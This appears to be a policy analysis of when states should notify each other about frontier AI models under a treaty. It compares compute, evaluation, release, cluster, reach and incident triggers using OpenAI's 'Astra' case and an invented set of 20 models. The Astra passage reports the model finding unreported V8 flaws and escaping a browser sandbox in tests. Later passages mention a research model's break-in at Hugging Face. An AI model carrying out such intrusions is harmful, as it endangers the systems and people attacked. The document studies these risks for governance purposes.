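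Pre-training had presumably ended by 6 August, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on "Astra-class" models between 20 July and 6 August, and this kind of reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model. Erben and colleagues say training runs typically take two to six months. Pre-training would therefore have begun by 6 June if it took two months, or by 6 February if it took six. LifeArchitect's web page *GPT 6* estimates that training started around January and pre-training ended around July, which fits these limits but is an outsider's guess.

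On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" the cyberattack risk, and it published the warning the next day. The model's latest training data also dates from 6 August, so OpenAI probably based the warning on tests of an unfinished version. On 1 September the company confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level. It began the rollout on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and promised paying customers access "in the coming days".

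The table shows when a notice would have been due under each trigger. Entries that depend on when training started are based on the assumption that pre-training lasted at least two months.

| Moment the notice falls due | Date for Astra | Days before the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment of chips | Unknown; before 6 June | More than 89 |
| Start of the run | Unknown; 6 June at the latest | At least 89 |
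| Crossing of 10²⁵ FLOP | Unknown; 9 June at the latest, at the example's speed | At least 86 |
| Crossing of 10²⁶ FLOP | Unknown; 5 July at the latest, at the example's speed | At least 60 |
| End of pre-training | Unknown; 6 August at the latest | At least 28 |
| First internal use | Unknown; "weeks before launch" | Unknown |
| Thirty days before release | 4 August | 30 |
| Critical level "cannot be ruled out" | 7 August | 27 |
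| End of all training before release | Unknown; 6 August at the earliest | At most 28 |
| Critical level confirmed | 1 September | 2 |
| Release | 3 September | 0 |

The phrase about internal use comes from OpenAI. Some staff must have been working with Astra by 7 August, since the company paused part of that work. The commentator Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents rose sharply in late July, and guesses that they got access then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted period before wider internal use as a coding agent, so several dates for the first internal use may be defensible. Whichever is chosen, a capability notice on 7 August probably gave little or no warning of it.

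The period before release lasted 27 days partly because OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. A company that found the same ability but kept to its original schedule would have given other states less time.

A two-week grace period like the EU's would have used up much of this warning. If it had started on 7 August, it would have ended on 21 August, 13 days before the rollout. Starting it at the confirmation on 1 September would have moved the end to 15 September, 12 days after the rollout. It is also unclear when Washington could have notified anyone. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman told reporters that OpenAI had followed its "standard testing process" with the government, but he declined to describe that process.

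### Earlier notice or better information

A notice when OpenAI committed its chips would have given other states at least three months' warning, if pre-training lasted two months or more. They would have learned that an American company was about to train a very large model, but not that cyberattacks would be the main concern. A notice 30 days before release could also have left out the most dangerous ability, even if it gave a launch date. It would have been due on 4 August, three days before OpenAI announced its concerns.

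The company learned much more in the 25 days after its August warning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of an operating system from an ordinary user account.

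A cybersecurity agency with those details could press for browser repairs first. But if it had waited for the confirmation on 1 September, it would have had two days.

Some preparations require early notice more than detailed information. Erben and colleagues give the example of a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its equipment and assign experts before it can evaluate a model. If that regulator had started on 7 August, it would have been ready on 4 September, a day after the rollout began. An earlier compute notice would have been enough, even without information about Astra's capabilities.

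Repairs take longer still, and the developer has a head start. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used Astra to find weaknesses and help fix them. A foreign government that receives only a notice has to start the same work without the model.

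## Combining triggers in one notification scheme

The Astra case shows that early notices reveal little about the danger and informative ones come late. A treaty could require both kinds of notice. It could arrange the triggers in a sequence, with each notice adding to the one before, or list them as alternatives, so that meeting any one of them requires a notice.

### Sequences and either-or rules

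The three triggers can be used in sequence. When a planned training run meets the compute threshold, the developer's government opens a file on the model by sending other states a short notice of the run's planned size and dates. The model is then evaluated for dangerous capabilities. After a low result, the government only needs to add a line to the file, while a high result requires a second notice that names the field of danger. At deployment, the government closes the file with the launch date and a description of the safeguards. If the model turns out to be harmless, the state has disclosed little more than the size and timing of the training run.

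This arrangement has two gaps. A model trained below the compute threshold never gets a file, however dangerous it is. If the developer never releases a model, as with the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, its file stays open. For such models, the treaty would need another closing event, such as deletion of the weights, or an update every six months for as long as the developer keeps the model.

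An either-or rule avoids the first gap, because a small model can still trigger a notice through its test results or its release. But it treats all three triggers as equally alarming, so other states would receive the same kind of notice about a routine product launch as about a model that can hack into power stations.

A sequence also differs from a rule that requires notice only once all the conditions are met, where the deadline depends on whichever condition comes last. The hypothetical model in the previous section had its chips committed on day −14, its final tests on day 180 and its release on day 210. Under an "all" rule, notice would be due on the day of release, with no warning, while under an either-or rule it would be due 224 days earlier.

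### Twenty invented models

The example below shows each rule's tradeoff between missed cases and needless notices. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose developers finish 20 models in a year and 4 of them are dangerous.

| Models | Number | Above the compute threshold | High test result | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flagship product | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
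| Dangerous research model kept in-house | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous small model distilled from a larger one | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous in-house model, tested half-heartedly | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless large products | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless large product with a false alarm in testing | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless large in-house model | 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless large in-house model with a false alarm | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
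| Harmless small products | 6 | No | No | Yes |
| Harmless small in-house models | 2 | No | No | No |

False alarms are realistic because tests use substitute tasks, which a model may pass without being able to do real harm.

| Rule | Missed cases | Needless notices | All notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Evaluation alone | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Release alone | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| All three must be met | 3 | 1 | 2 |
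| Any one is enough | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Both compute and evaluation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Either compute or evaluation | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The "all" rule misses three of the four dangerous models, because a developer can escape it by avoiding any one condition. The "any" rule misses none, but it produces notices about 18 of the 20 models, and officials who receive that many may stop reading them closely.

Evaluation alone looks best on these numbers, but that result depends on developers testing all 20 models thoroughly. With compute as a first filter, they would have to test only 11. If opening a file required only a domestic report, other states would hear about the four models that meet both conditions, but not about two dangerous ones. If opening a file required a notice to other states, they would hear about all 11 and later receive a second, more serious notice about four. They would still not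 hear about the distilled model. Letting a high test result open a file as well would cover that model and produce the last row of the table.

Which rule is best depends on how bad each error is. Suppose a missed case does as much harm as m needless notices. The total harm is then

- 2 + m for evaluation alone
- 1 + 3m for all three
- 8 for either compute or evaluation
- 14 for any one

Evaluation alone beats "either compute or evaluation" only if a missed dangerous model does less than six times as much harm as a needless notice (m < 6). The "all" rule beats evaluation alone only if a needless notice does more than twice as much harm as a missed dangerous model (m < 0.5). Even a government very protective of its companies would find that weighting hard to defend.

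In this example, adding release to "either compute or evaluation" produces six more needless notices and no benefit. But if the developer of the distilled model had also tested it half-heartedly, only its release would have triggered a notice, and including release would be worthwhile for m above 6.

Combining triggers works best when they fail for unrelated reasons. In the example, compute misses a quarter of the dangerous models, evaluation a quarter and release a half. If those failures were independent, an "any" rule would miss only

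1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32

of dangerous models, or about 3%. In practice they may go together. A developer that wants to avoid attention can distil a small model, test it lightly and keep it in-house, and so avoid all three triggers at once. Negotiators therefore shouldn't multiply the error rates of separate triggers and expect the result to hold against a developer that is trying to hide a model.

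### Treaty drafts and their aims

Several published designs combine triggers, but mostly to stop or license training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft agreement would ban training above one compute threshold and monitor it above a lower one.

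Before a monitored run starts, the state must report it to an international technical body and provide the training code, an estimate of the compute and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The body can ask for checkpoints during training and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also evaluate finished models, mainly to check whether the thresholds need to change. Scher and his co-authors would rather limit training based on a model's abilities, but they note that nobody can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do.

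The draft has the technical body share information about every declared run with the United States and China. *Article IV*, a version of the same clause on the website for the book If Anyone Builds It, instead has the agency keep this information to itself unless it finds a violation. Both versions use the same trigger, so a trigger for reporting to an international body doesn't settle whether other states are notified.

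An appendix to the draft comes much closer to a duty to inform. It describes stages that could lead up to the full agreement. In the second stage, the United States and China notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. They also make annual confidential disclosures about the purpose and capabilities of each "high-consequence AI system", the hardware that runs it, and the locations and capacities of data centres, but keep model weights and algorithms secret. The stated purpose is to keep either side from mistaking rapid AI progress for preparations to attack. Scher and colleagues call the stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation, and don't say what the thresholds should be. Still, this is the only one of these designs in which states notify each other directly of both training and deployment.

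Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which aims to let development continue unless its risks become unacceptable. Once a model passes a compute threshold, public AI safety institutes evaluate it at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings, and accredited private auditors examine the developer's security and management. If an institute finds the risk unacceptable, the state must ensure that development pauses. The listed provisions don't separately require states to notify each other, so other governments would depend on what the institutes share. They might also have to accept results they can't reproduce, because an institute may get access to the inner workings only of models from its own country.

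*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national rules. Companies would first tell their own government about planned frontier training runs, and later submit a risk assessment and perhaps seek approval. Models would also be tested before release, a second trigger that covers even those below the compute threshold for notification. An international agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise the national rules and monitor compliance. Belfield wants this agency to promote AI and share its benefits as well as make it safe.

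Belfield's plan contains two ideas that are useful for notification. National institutes could tell each other, for example, that a named company intends to begin training on 1 September. Whenever a company releases a frontier model, the agency could also check whether it had notified the authorities beforehand, so that release serves as a check on the earlier trigger. However, the plan built on American reporting rules that Washington revoked four months later, so its first step is now missing in the country where it matters most.

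| Design | Aim | What fires, and when | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, full agreement | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe | A planned run above the monitored threshold, before it starts | Report to a technical body; no training without American and Chinese approval |
| Scher and colleagues, second stage | Reduce misunderstanding between the United States and China | Major training runs and deployments, in advance; a fixed date each year | Notice to the other side; confidential annual disclosure |
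| Scholefield and colleagues | Allow development only while risks are acceptable | A compute threshold, then evaluations at intervals during development | Audits; a pause if the risk is unacceptable |
| Belfield | Safe development with shared benefits | A planned frontier run; later, any release | Domestic report, tests and perhaps approval; international monitoring |

Early compute triggers are common in such plans. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include approval by an authority before training. But a trigger that suits a ban or a licence may not suit a duty to inform. Someone who believes that one missed run could end in human extinction will accept any number of needless reports, which in the example above means a very large m. States that only want warning of new cyber threats would receive far too many notices about weak models if they used the same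 threshold.

A licence also gives developers a reason to come forward, since they can't lawfully train without one, whereas a duty to inform offers them nothing in return. Belfield would add an incentive by making access to advanced chips conditional on taking part, but this works only for countries that have to import the chips.

Negotiators' aims also affect how much weight they give to verification. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that the most accurate conditions for relaxing a cap on training compute are generally the hardest to verify. He ranks accuracy first, but assumes the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. States that afraid would tolerate more intrusion and ambiguity. On notification, the United States and China have so far agreed only to set up a channel for incidents, which suggests they are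 much less afraid. A trigger they can both check is therefore probably more useful to them than one that tracks danger closely.

### Triggers based on the developer

A treaty could apply to companies above a certain revenue or research budget, whatever models they build. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for regulating companies instead of models. Brundage and colleagues, a large group that includes both of them, make a related case for auditing whole organisations. They warn that examining one component alone can lead to false conclusions, because risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and management.

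In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, much of the danger came from how OpenAI ran its evaluation and handled early warnings, so other states would have learned little from a notice about the main research model. A duty attached to the company would have covered that model, GPT-5.6 Sol and the evaluation together.

A financial threshold is also harder to avoid by technical means. Distilling a model or moving compute from training to inference doesn't reduce a company's revenue. Better algorithms don't make the threshold obsolete either, at least while frontier development remains expensive. Few companies would qualify, and Belfield expected that regulators would need to deal with only five to ten.

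Revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new laboratory with rich investors may have no revenue, while a large retailer may have high revenue and train no models. Research spending is a better guide, but companies can divide it among subsidiaries or label it as ordinary engineering. If the threshold is $1 billion and a company spends $600 million at home and another $600 million through a foreign subsidiary, neither amount exceeds the threshold, and the two governments would have to exchange accounts to discover that the total does. A dollar threshold would also favour countries where engineers and electricity are cheap.

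A financial threshold also doesn't establish when a state should send a notice. A company's revenue may exceed the threshold years before it builds a dangerous model, and a rival already knows that a famous company is large. The treaty can use the threshold to define which companies fall under the duty, as part of California's law does, but it would still need an event or a date to make each notice due.

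### Triggers based on reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, defines a model's reach as the number of people who directly interact with it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

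A trigger based on reach covers harms that frontier tests miss. A chatbot with a slight political bias makes little difference to one conversation, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people use it every day, even if the model isn't especially capable. A user count for each country could also help a state decide whom to notify. Under existing environmental treaties, this depends on which neighbours a project may affect.

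Reach is a weak trigger, though, for the dangers that concern most negotiators. Röttger and colleagues themselves say that it "does not plausibly cause catastrophes" on its own. A reach trigger also produces no notice until after release, when the model has gained users. Developers can't reliably count the users of a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run a copy without registering. Users' locations also don't show where the victims will be, since an attacker in one country can use a model against a hospital in another where nobody has an account. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in had only a few users, all at OpenAI.

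Reach could still help a government decide how urgently to act on a notice it has already received. A dangerous flaw in a model with 100 million users calls for a faster response than the same flaw in a model with 100 users.

### Triggers based on computing clusters

States could also notify each other when someone in their territory owns or builds a large computing cluster. This trigger fires earlier than the others because a developer needs the chips before it can train. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months. A notice at the start of construction would give other states that much more warning than a later compute notice.

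Alongside their training thresholds, Scher and colleagues would require states to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and to update the register at least every 90 days. States would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. Registries of chip locations are even more common than advance approval, appearing in seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared.

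Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them without judging a model's abilities or reading its code. A cluster trigger also works for continuous training, where no separate run begins. But a cluster notice doesn't tell other states how the chips will be used, since the same building can train a model in the spring and serve customers in the summer. A treaty meant only to inform would probably need a much higher threshold than 16 chips, perhaps around the 10,000 H100-equivalents that satellites can usually find, to avoid thousands of notices about ordinary businesses.

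Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous training needs less hardware, inspecting declared sites and tracking new chips will remain workable, but searching for hidden clusters will become intractable. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A cluster trigger would therefore be more reliable if states introduced it early, before many more chips had spread.

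A treaty would also have to specify whether the duty to notify falls on the state hosting the data centre, the developer's home state, or both. If an American company rents a data centre abroad, the host state can register the building without knowing who uses it, while the US government may know about the training run but have no cluster on its territory to report.

### Incidents and regular notices

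An incident trigger covers models that every earlier trigger missed. In the example of 20 models, a small, lightly tested in-house model might be discovered only when it broke into someone's network. Incidents may also build support for stricter rules. Scholefield and colleagues argue that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm. They want states to require companies to report incidents and to let citizens report them too.

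Apart from lateness, the main weakness of incident reports between states is that they can amount to confessions. A government whose military model has entered a foreign network may prefer to stay silent rather than explain what the model was doing there. Even a civilian incident can lead to claims for damages. The country where the harm occurred may also be the first to discover it, without knowing whose model was responsible, so a treaty should let the victim send the first notice and require the other side to answer.

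Notices due on fixed dates avoid much of the argument about triggers. Each state could report every three months on its most capable models, whether or not anything had happened. A developer couldn't postpone a report by delaying a test, and receiving states would have less reason to read a routine report as a sign of alarm. Regular reports also suit models that change gradually or stay in-house for years.

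Periodic reports are slow, however. Other states would wait half the reporting interval, on average, to hear about an event. That is about six months under the annual disclosures that Scher and colleagues describe. OpenAI warned about Astra 27 days before its release. If reports were due every 91 days, on dates unrelated to the company's schedule, the chance of one falling between the warning and the release would be 27/91, or about 30%. With annual reports it would be about 7%.

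The annual disclosures would also need a definition, because somebody has to decide which systems are "high-consequence". A state could instead list every model above a low compute threshold, which is easier to check but produces a longer report. For audits, Brundage and colleagues recommend examining slow-changing matters, such as management and safety culture, at regular intervals and carrying out extra reviews after major changes, including releases and serious incidents. The same division would suit states, which could cover hardware and research programmes in the regular report and send a separate notice of alarming test results within days.

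### Military and state-run projects

Most of these triggers are designed for companies that sell products. A defence ministry that trains its own model has no revenue or registered customers, and it may never release the model. It can hide its research budget inside a larger one. It may test the model thoroughly, but the results would be among its most closely guarded secrets.

Compute and cluster triggers apply more easily to government projects, provided that the duty to notify falls on the state itself. Scher and colleagues' draft covers training runs "conducted by the Party or any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes government laboratories. Scholefield and colleagues say their treaty would "ideally" cover public and military models. They also reject the exemption that some other proposals give to a joint international research institute. Belfield's plan is mainly about companies,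 so its first reports could leave out military projects unless governments widened their scope.

States may not declare these projects even if the text covers them. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but could appear as governments recognise what is at stake. They expect even classified programmes to have bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. Other states would therefore have some chance of finding undeclared hardware, but much less chance of learning which model was trained on it.

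Exempting military projects might help negotiators reach an agreement, but it would let a company keep a model outside the treaty by training it under a defence contract. A narrower concession would let a state report the size and dates of a military training run while withholding its purpose and test results. Other states would lose the most useful part of the notice, but a government could not remove a model from the count merely by classifying it.
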